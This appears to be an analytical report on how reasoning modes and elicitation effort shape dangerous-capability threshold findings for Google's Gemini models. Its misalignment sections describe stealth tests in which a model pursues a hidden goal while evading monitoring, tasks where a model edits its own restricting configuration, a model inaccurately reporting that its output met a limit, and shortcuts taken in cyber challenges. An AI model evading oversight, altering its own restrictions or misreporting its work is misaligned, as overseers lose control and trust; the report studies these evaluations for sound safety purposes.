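# Reasoning Modes, Elicitation Effort and Dangerous-Capability Thresholds in Frontier AI Models

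## Capability thresholds, reasoning modes and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help cause severe harm, such as assist a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, run these tests around the time of release and compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

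A model's score on these tests depends heavily on how the testers run it. Many current models have an optional setting in which they use far more computation before answering. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in such a setting, called Deep Think, and reported in February 2026 that the model stayed below the alert thresholds in four of five risk domains. In the fifth, cyber, it stayed below the higher, critical level. Readers can judge these results only if they know what the two kinds of threshold are, what Deep Think does, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

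### How a threshold system works

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sets the rules for Google's system. The first version came out in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.0, from September 2025, was in force when Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The work begins with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Google's specialists and outside partners looked for bottlenecks, the steps of an attack that are both very complex and indispensable. For cyberattacks, they started from real-world threat intelligence, chose a representative set of attacks, and asked which skills an attacker would need. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which accompanied an earlier model, lists four of these skills: reconnaissance,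 building tools, using tools, and staying hidden.

Google uses the threat model to derive a critical capability level (CCL), the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to make one of these paths to severe harm possible. Google defines a CCL as the level at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", so a CCL describes the model with its safeguards off. A model reaches the current cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

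These definitions change over time. In August 2025, the cyber level of the same name still had a numerical threshold, requiring "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, described the September 2025 revision as sharpening the definitions to focus on the most critical threats. "CCL not reached" therefore means something slightly different from one year's document to the next.

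Google runs early warning evaluations, which are tests based on the threat model, to find out how close a model is to a CCL. For the four cyber skills, it used 48 capture-the-flag challenges from an outside vendor, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Cybersecurity experts then review the scores and individual runs before deciding whether the model has reached the CCL.

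Google sets an alert threshold below the CCL because models keep improving between tests, which it runs at fixed intervals and when it sees a large jump in capability. The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a frontier model does not reach the alert threshold today, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. That assumption depends on measuring today's model correctly and guessing the pace of progress correctly. An error in either makes the buffer thinner than it looks. Google reserves the right to test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

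An alert threshold does not have to be a test score. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold based mainly on the model's general capabilities and the opinions of fifteen experts (eight internal, seven external). The experts had probed the model and estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with its help. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the system on roughly this point, saying that it relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

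Google's response depends on which threshold the model has crossed. At an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the CCL is and draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. It may also reset the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant. At a CCL for misuse, Google may release the model only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends tighter protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

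A model below all of these levels needs no safety case. Google deems its risk acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to the harms in question. A finding of "below" therefore takes the place of a safety case, so the judgment that the risk is acceptable relies heavily on test results.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High is for capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical is for capability that could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which covers novel weapons.

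### What a reasoning mode does

A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model spends more computation on a problem before answering. The model writes out its intermediate work, called a chain of thought, in one long chain, several parallel ones, or both. Useful chains depend on training as well as length. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them. OpenAI reports that this teaches the models to refine their thinking, switch strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

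Google describes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a model that uses "parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once". On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, it scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 60.7%, compared with 31.6% for 2.5 Pro.

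The comparison mixes the effects of longer thinking, which uses extra computation when the model answers (inference compute), with those of extra training beforehand. Google had trained 2.5 Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and had given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems. Three months later, Google was packaging Deep Think differently, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) presents it as "an optional setting" of the main model.

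The name "Deep Think" also covers more than one configuration at any given time. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported in 2025 that the public product was a faster variant of the system that had achieved a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. The full system needed hours per problem, and Google gave it only to a selected group of mathematicians and researchers. The version in Google's own safety tests also differed slightly from the one it launched, in the prompt that starts the thinking and in how the servers handled long outputs. Google did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, and they do sound minor, but a test result still applies to the particular configuration tested.

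### What elicitation covers

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that fails a hacking challenge when it gets one try and no tools may solve the same challenge with a command line, a place to keep notes and twenty tries. Testers can improve the prompt, supply tools, allow more attempts, raise the computing budget or train the model further on similar tasks. Much of the effort usually goes into the scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out.

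Google's test scores for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think depended on several such choices. For research engineering, Google used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. It ran them in a scaffold from METR with minimal changes, gave the model at least twenty attempts per task, and combined the runs to estimate performance within a total budget of 32 hours. In the cyber tests, it counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, allowing ten or twenty attempts per challenge in one suite and up to fifty in the other.

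The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once about 40% of the time with ten tries and about 92% of the time with fifty.

A reasoning mode can be seen as another means of elicitation. Turning on Deep Think, like allowing more attempts, uses computing power to elicit a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and further sections on elicitation for cyber and for manipulation.

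### Three readings of one sentence

As a summary of the February 2026 result, "Deep Think keeps Gemini 3.1 Pro below the thresholds" can mean three things, and a reader could accept one while rejecting another.

One reading is that the model stays below the thresholds even with Deep Think on, which is what Google claimed. On this reading, using Deep Think makes the test harder to dismiss as weak, and is not what keeps the model below the thresholds. A model that falls short with its strongest reasoning setting presumably falls short without it too. The claim therefore depends on Deep Think, as tested, having been the strongest setting.

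According to the model card, Google found that on cyber tasks the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it once inference costs were counted, and no better even at high levels of inference. This is evidence that Deep Think adds little on cyber tasks, but not that it makes the model less capable. A comparison at equal cost measures value for money. If one Deep Think attempt costs as much as five ordinary ones (an illustrative figure), it has to beat the best of five, and it may well lose. The result also isn't evidence that having the mode makes the model safer, because an attacker can leave Deep Think off and keep everything the ordinary model can do.

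Finally, the sentence can mean that Google keeps the *product* below a threshold by withholding the mode. Google did limit access. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes its February announcement that Deep Think was open to subscribers of the top-priced Ultra plan and, through the API, to selected researchers, engineers and enterprises. Restricting a powerful setting can reduce risk, but it is a mitigation, and a CCL concerns the model before mitigations. Under Google's framework, the scope of a deployment counts at a later stage, when Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards for a model that has already reached a capability level. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after mitigations, because low capability can hide weak safeguards and strong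 safeguards can hide high capability. Google separates the two in its own reporting. It tested 2.5 Deep Think without the safeguards it later launched with, and its October 2026 finding on Gemini 4 Argon, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, explicitly concerns "the unmitigated model".

### The best configuration counts

Behind all this is a principle that threshold systems need, even where nobody has written it down in these words: for threshold purposes, a model's capability is that of the best configuration a relevant actor can reach. If *C* is the set of configurations within that actor's reach (every combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning mode and budget) and *s*(*c*) is what the model can do in configuration *c*, then

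$$\text{capability} = \max_{c \in C} s(c).$$

Adding an optional mode makes *C* larger, and the maximum over a larger set can only rise or stay the same. An optional reasoning mode therefore cannot bring a model below a threshold that it would otherwise have crossed.

This depends on the reasoning mode being optional. If a developer retrained a model to always reason in a new way and withdrew the old version, the new model could be weaker. But it would be a different model and would need its own tests.

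There are three reasons to count configurations that the developer does not sell. First, users can rebuild some of them. Anyone with ordinary access can put the same question to a model many times and ask it to choose among the answers, which is a crude form of parallel thinking, though they cannot so easily rebuild the extra training. Second, someone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards and run the model however they like. Third, the developer's own staff may use settings that no customer sees.

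Google's wording is close to the principle but softer. Google commits to using "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute to assess the systems that people "will likely" build with the model, and concedes that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. OpenAI is more direct in one place. Its Critical level for cyber refers to what a "tool-augmented model" can do, in the text reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which placed a model at that level for the first time, described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

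The main room for disagreement is over who counts as a "relevant actor". Google's CBRN level concerns people with low to medium resources, so a configuration that is very expensive per question arguably falls outside it. The cost comparisons above, which proved nothing about safety, are therefore relevant here. A state-backed hacking group has a much larger *C*. A model could evade human oversight without any outside attacker, so the configurations that matter for that level include those in which Google itself runs the model.

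No tester can try every configuration, so the best score a team gets is a lower bound on the model's maximum. If the test is sound, a score above a threshold can establish that the model has crossed it, but a lower score doesn't show how much further someone else could get.

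## What developers have reported with a reasoning mode on

Between August 2025 and October 2026, Google published threshold results for four of its leading models: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, most recently, Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had the reasoning mode built in. Google published no separate Deep Think results for Gemini 3 Pro, but it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly with the mode on.

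| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Alert threshold reached; CCL left open | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the CCL for biology |
| Cyber | Alert threshold reached; below CCL | Alert threshold reached; below CCL | Alert threshold reached; below CCL | Google cannot rule out that it approaches the CCL |
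| Machine-learning research | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | No significant end-to-end acceleration found |
| Misalignment | Below CCLs | Below CCLs | Below alert threshold | Google cannot rule out that it approaches a tracked level for stealth |
| Harmful manipulation | No level defined yet | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold | Not among the levels Google flagged |

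The entries within a row do not all measure the same thing, because Google changed its tests, tools and numbers of attempts over time and rewrote its definition of the CBRN level between August and November 2025. The CBRN row appears to show Google's models becoming safer in late 2025 and more dangerous again a year later, but the test scores show no such dip.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google had already tested several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it ran the full set of evaluations again on 2.5 Deep Think because the new model differed so much from them. Deep Think performed similarly to earlier models or somewhat better in cyber, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (the domain Google later renamed misalignment). The new alert was in CBRN.

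Google DeepMind tested Deep Think's cyber capabilities with two suites of hacking challenges. The first tests whether a model can carry out attacks on its own. Deep Think solved 73 of the 76 easy challenges (college student level), all 13 medium ones (graduate student level) and 3 of the 13 hard ones (experienced professional level). The second, the key skills benchmark, is built around the four skills from Google's threat model. Deep Think solved 6 of its 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

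Google placed the model below the cyber CCL because it struggled with the hard challenges, which Google considers the closest to real attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. Google had mitigations in place and continued testing more frequently.

Google acknowledged that a model unable to complete an attack alone may still help a person a great deal with phases of the attack that the autonomous suite leaves out. The score of 3 out of 13 is therefore evidence about unaided attacks, and Google relied on the key skills benchmark to judge how much the model would help a human attacker.

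Deep Think averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, where 1 is the score of a carefully produced human solution. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, which it withheld for security reasons. Deep Think beat 2.5 Pro on some tasks and lost to it on others. Google used this result for both of its machine-learning capability levels, reasoning that a model so far from automating research was very unlikely to speed it up much. It entered "Likely no" for the second level, rather than the "No" it used elsewhere.

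The tests for deceptive alignment measure two abilities that a model would need to evade human control. In the stealth challenges, the model pursues a hidden goal while being monitored. In one, it plays a customer-support agent who can close more tickets by breaking company rules, as long as the occasional checks don't catch it. In the situational awareness challenges, it must work out facts about its own set-up and act on them, for example by editing a configuration file that restricts it. Deep Think solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, about the same as earlier models.

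In the CBRN tests, by contrast, Deep Think had the best score of any Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark. Google shuffled the answer options over a hundred runs so that a bias toward one position, such as the second, would not raise a model's score. Domain experts graded Deep Think's free-text answers and found many more detailed than those of earlier models and some potentially usable, though the model did not consistently get past all the bottleneck steps. The fifteen red-teamers found that, compared with web searches, it gave substantial help in some parts of the path to an attack.

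Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, so it launched Deep Think with extra safeguards and an internal safety case. The safeguards included rate limits, usage monitoring by an automated system and then by human reviewers, and action against abusive accounts.

The new alert therefore came from the domain where Google tests knowledge and planning, mostly through questions and expert judgment. Deep Think added little on the tests in which a model acts in a loop with tools. This is consistent with longer reasoning helping more with some kinds of task than with others, though the model's extra training may explain part of the difference.

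### Gemini 3 Pro and the new definitions

Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve hard key skills challenges in cybersecurity, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report gives the Gemini 2.5 models' score as six; the August card had credited 2.5 Deep Think with four. In two of the eleven, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both challenges as solved.

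Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts per challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 50 on the hard challenges. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and tools that the older models lacked, including web search and a tool for reading long files. It acknowledged that these changes rule out a strict comparison and said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping conditions constant. That is the right priority for a threshold decision, but it means nobody can tell how much of the jump from six to eleven came from the model and how much from better tools.

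With eleven of twelve challenges solved, the benchmark could no longer show that a model was below the CCL. Google had expected this and had built a second set of 13 challenges with the same outside partner. The old challenges each test one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the new ones simulate whole attacks. The model might have to scout a network, break into one machine, map what it can reach from there, and break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google called these results preliminary and concluded from them that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

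The reason for the below-CCL verdict had changed by November. In August, Google had described the hard challenges as representative of real-world scenarios, and 2.5 Deep Think stayed below the CCL because it failed on them. By November, a model could solve nearly all of them and stayed below only because of its results on the tougher set. There is a good case for using the tougher set, since real attackers need to complete a whole chain of attacks, which is harder than any single step. The new set also covers all seven attack patterns in the research that Google's cyber testing draws on.

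But the CCL concerns help to human attackers, who could take over where the model gets stuck. A model that completes eleven of twelve single steps but none of the full attacks might be quite useful to them. The count of 0 out of 13 gives no partial credit, so it can't show how far the model got, and thirteen challenges is a small sample.

Google also worked with outside specialists to study more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years. It estimated what each phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. It used those estimates to interpret the challenge results but did not publish the resulting figures.

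For CBRN, the model moved in the opposite direction and fell below the alert threshold. The definition of the CCL also changed between August and November. In August, a model reached the CCL if somebody could use it to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, a model reached it only if it could help low- to medium-resourced actors enough in a set of reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

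Including medium-resourced actors probably makes the level easier to reach. Requiring additional expected harm makes it harder, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and how bad it would be. Under the old wording, a model could count as dangerous for making an amateur much more capable, but now that added capability counts only to the extent that it would lead to harm.

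Google DeepMind attributed the change of status to the revised framework, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm. It said its earlier assessments had focused mainly on capability in isolation. It also reported that further analysis had shown that 2.5 Deep Think had not reached the CCL, a question left open in August.

The test scores support the view that Gemini 3 Pro was no weaker. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, with a notable gain over 2.5 Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Yet the red-teamers were much less impressed than in August. They found that the model offered minimal help beyond what is on the web, mostly by saving time. One possible reason is that in November, each stage of a scenario came with a short summary of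 what an internet search alone would yield. A reviewer with that summary is less likely to credit the model with information that anyone could find.

Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and co-funded it. Some of the novices had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Google gave no figures from the trial. It said it wanted a laboratory trial because computer-based tests are uncertain proxies for harm when so much depends on laboratory skill.

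The definition, the evidence and the model all changed between Google's August and November verdicts on CBRN, and the November model was not a dedicated Deep Think version. In Google's February 2026 results, a newer model tested with Deep Think on was still below the alert threshold. The absence of Deep Think therefore can't be the whole explanation for the drop in November, which leaves the new definition and the new way of gathering evidence.

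Google changed other levels in the same revision. It removed the separate level for autonomous cyberattacks and retired its test suite. It also cut the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace from the level for speeding up AI research, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and added the level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues explained that large-scale use of advanced research models inside the company would from then on also call for a safety case once a model reached the relevant level.

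### The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026

In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing safety results for the upgrade, and critics objected. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of safety and performance documents, lists a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Whether this broke Google's own rules depends on whether Deep Think is more than a setting of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind says it assesses the risks of a new frontier model at its first external release, and assesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". If Deep Think is only a setting, the November assessment arguably covers it. But Google ran a full evaluation of 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 because it was so different from 2.5 Pro. An upgrade that makes the strongest setting stronger looks like a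 material increase in performance, even if it isn't called a new model.

Google regularly uses one model's results to assess another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on results from the more capable Gemini 3 Pro. If the stronger model is below a threshold, the weaker one should be too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for a model released in September 2026, relies on the evaluation of Gemini 3.7 Flash because Google found no meaningful new capabilities in the domains it tests. Neither argument works for an upgraded Deep Think. It is stronger than ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, so the ordinary model's results can't show that it is below a threshold, and a claim that the upgrade made no relevant difference would need its own evidence.

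Google may have run tests without publishing the results. A similar dispute arose a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be transparent about its risk assessments. A spokesperson replied on 2 April 2025 that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. Google later named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first of its models to reach the cyber alert threshold, so the report would have been more than a formality.

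The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, dated 19 February 2026, contains the first published threshold results for Deep Think in the Gemini 3 series. It does not mention the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think by name.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro, row by row

Google DeepMind reported its February 2026 results in a single table with one row for each of the five domains. It referred readers to the November report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the methods.

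**CBRN.** Google reported that with Deep Think on, the model could give "highly accurate and actionable information". But it did not offer information novel enough, or complete and detailed enough at the critical stages, to make a large difference to attackers with low to medium resources. In November, Google had called the information from Gemini 3 Pro accurate and "occasionally actionable". The status is the same in both documents, but the newer description is closer to the capability level. Google gave no CBRN scores, so estimating how far the model remains from that level depends on expert judgment.

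**Cyber** is the only row with results for both settings. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. With Deep Think, 3.1 Pro did worse than without it at equal cost, and no better with a large budget.

The row doesn't give counts of solved challenges, so readers can't tell whether 3.1 Pro completed any of the 13 simulated attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete. This omission matters more in this domain than in others because the safety buffer had offered no assurance here since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold, so Google had to show that each new model fell short of the CCL itself.

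The method for testing harmful manipulation comes from an experiment Google had run for Gemini 3 Pro, with 610 participants recruited online in Britain. Some talked to a model with instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google compared participants' opinions before and after, and recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

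On the measures of belief change, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think had a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 against the baseline without AI, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 20% of the people in the flashcard group had changed their minds (an illustrative figure), an odds ratio of 3.6 would correspond to about 47% in the chatbot group. That is a sizeable effect, but Google placed it below the alert threshold. The capability level, which Google calls exploratory, requires systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as a likely result, and an online study of opinions can provide only limited evidence of that.

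**Machine-learning research.** The average RE-Bench score was 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both are above the human reference solution. In November, Google had given the model sixteen two-hour attempts at each task and generally took the best result. To see how much luck affected the score, Google ran 24 attempts and repeatedly drew samples of sixteen from them.

In February's standout task, the model had to speed up a language-model fine-tuning script without changing what the script does. It cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution, and scored twice the human baseline. If the average covers the same five tasks as in November, the other four averaged about 1.09, so much of the lead over the human reference came from this task.

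In August 2025, Google had explained a "below" finding partly by saying that the model lagged behind human performance overall. That explanation no longer worked for a model that averaged 1.27, and Google now said only that the average was below the alert threshold, whose value it did not state in the card's text. If the threshold applies to the same average, it must be above 1.27. A high threshold is defensible because the tasks are short and self-contained, while the CCL for automation requires a model that can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities. Readers cannot tell from the published score how close the model is to the threshold.

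The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also can't isolate the effect of the reasoning mode. Google labelled the 1.27, but not the 1.04, as a Deep Think result, so the gain may come from the newer model, the mode, or both.

**Misalignment.** Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think performed similarly on the stealth challenges to Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved one of four. It was clearly stronger on situational awareness, succeeding almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one of these, "max tokens", the task requires more text than a configuration file allows the model to write at a time, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own configuration.

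Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges, the same number as 2.5 Deep Think. Google did not give a new total for 3.1 Pro, but said that its results on the remaining challenges were inconsistent and that it was therefore below the alert threshold. A model needs both situational awareness and stealth to reach the misalignment levels, so a model with weak stealth results does not reach them, however well it does on situational awareness.

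The cyber result casts doubt on the conclusions in the other rows, which depend on Deep Think being the model's strongest setting. Cyber is the only domain where Google published a comparison, and Deep Think showed no advantage there. RE-Bench and the misalignment challenges, like the cyber challenges, have the model work through a task in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. If Deep Think didn't help on those tasks either, ordinary 3.1 Pro might have scored higher than 1.27. Google published no ordinary-mode score to check this.

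The worry is smaller for CBRN, where the tests depend more on knowledge and explanation. CBRN is also the domain where 2.5 Deep Think had stood out from earlier models. Running RE-Bench in both settings would still have taken Google little work compared with a full evaluation, and it would have replaced an assumption with a measured result.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google next assessed models from its Flash line. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached neither a critical nor a tracked capability level under the April 2026 framework. Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, and Mowshowitz judged it to be much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash "in essentially all ways".

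In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the executive summary, Google reported that capability had increased significantly across its safety domains. Google could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. It had added new mitigations in response.

The quoted summary of Argon uses the word "approaching", which is weaker than a designation Google had set out in its November 2025 report. That designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", was for a model that might already have reached a critical capability level (CCL). For biology, "approaching" describes roughly what an alert threshold is meant to flag. For cyber, its meaning is less clear, because every leading Gemini model since 2.5 Pro had already triggered that alert. Google did not release Argon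 to everyone at once, which suggests that it saw a real difference.

Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that the first outside users were a group of trusted cyber defenders. Google said that these defenders and its own internal teams would get the model without its cyber guardrails. In cyber, at least, the model these users get is close to the unmitigated one that Google assessed, so its capability without safeguards matters in practice. For this group, Google has to rely on its selection of users to prevent misuse, as it relies on guardrails elsewhere.

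Argon also makes it harder to distinguish an ordinary mode from a reasoning mode. Google raised its output limit to a million tokens, compared with 64,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 192,000 for 2.5 Deep Think, a dedicated reasoning model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said this gives the model room to "think deeply" and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one run. An evaluation that stopped Argon at the older limits would miss much of what it can do, even if testers had switched nothing off.

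The biology results from February to October are a modest test of the safety buffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold in February, and eight months later Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CCL. Google's summary doesn't contradict the assumption behind the buffer, but this change came with a single new leading model, so the buffer can't have been much wider than one such step. The clean result in Gemini 3.7 Flash's August model card gave little warning of the change, because that model belongs to a less capable line.

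The stealth finding is also hard to interpret because Google changed its levels. In February, two exploratory CCLs covered stealth and situational awareness. Argon's summary instead uses one of the tracked levels that Google added in April, described as the potential to undermine or evade human oversight without additional mitigations. That description closely resembles the first of the two earlier critical levels. If the new level is much the same with a milder label, Argon may be near a level that Google would have called critical eight months earlier. If Google also lowered the requirements, the finding is less striking.

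Google also changed how it assessed AI research capability. Its verdict on the three earlier models had depended mainly on RE-Bench. For Argon, Google DeepMind added a broad assessment of how far AI had automated work inside its own laboratory. It found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the research end to end. This assessment addresses the level more directly than any benchmark score does, but it is harder for outsiders to repeat because the evidence comes from the company's daily work.

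The safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, while the February table took up less than two. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but found the report frustrating to use. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he called the layout of the thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also accused Google of some spin, because it compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. Readers need the same reference model throughout to see how quickly capability is rising.

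### Comparisons with other developers

Mowshowitz saw in Argon "the same story you see from OpenAI and Anthropic", with everyday safety problems becoming easier to manage while severe risks become harder to rule out as the models improve. The companies' verdicts are hard to compare, however. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber in September 2026, a month before Google said that Argon might be approaching its own critical level. This does not by itself show that Astra was the more dangerous model. Google's cyber CCL, which is about adding to the expected harm from high-impact attacks, sounds more like OpenAI's lower level, High, so a model could reach Google's critical level but only OpenAI's High.

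The developers' decision methods are also moving in the same direction. Mowshowitz described a trend towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. He thought this works if the company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if those in charge only want to look safe. He considered the three major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but said that none of them would commit to anything. Google has followed this trend. Its CBRN verdicts relied on expert judgment from the start, and by the time of Argon its verdict on AI research did too.

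Google DeepMind does compare Gemini with rival models on ordinary benchmarks, but differences in the number of attempts complicate the comparison. In August 2025, it put 2.5 Deep Think's 60.7% on the Mathematical Olympiad problems next to 21.4% for xAI's Grok 4 and 16.7% for OpenAI's o3. Deep Think's figure came from single attempts, while the rivals' figures came from an independent website that had picked the best of 32 answers. Deep Think's lead is less impressive than the attempt counts suggest, because the mode works on several lines of thought in parallel before giving one answer and so does some of the same repeated work within a single attempt.

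## How extra reasoning changes a dangerous-capability score

A longer chain of thought can improve a single attempt, while parallel chains work like extra attempts, so the two help on different tasks. Extra reasoning can also lower a score, and a mode that improves every attempt can still score below the ordinary model once testers account for its cost. Any of these effects could explain Google's finding that Deep Think did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro better at hacking.

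### What a longer chain adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A model that has to answer immediately has to use its first approach. If it can reason at more length first, it can write down a plan, work through the steps, check the results, and go back when something is wrong.

Small improvements in each step compound over a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about 11% of the time. If checking its work lets it fix half its mistakes, it gets each step right 90% of the time and completes the task about 35% of the time. On a task with only one step, the same checking would raise the success rate from 80% to 90%.

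Checking helps only if the model can tell a wrong result from a right one. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight current models at several effort levels, the settings that control how much a model reasons. On a set of software-engineering tasks, all eight checked their work more at higher effort, whether they passed or failed the task. On another benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's check found that it did not. The model's low-effort run passed.

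Feedback from outside the model can matter more than extra reasoning. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 15, 17 and 23 of 60 trials at low, medium and high effort when it received feedback. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11. High effort gave the best result in both conditions, though chance may explain part of the difference in samples this small. But GLM-5.1 did slightly better at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it.

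### What parallel chains add

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

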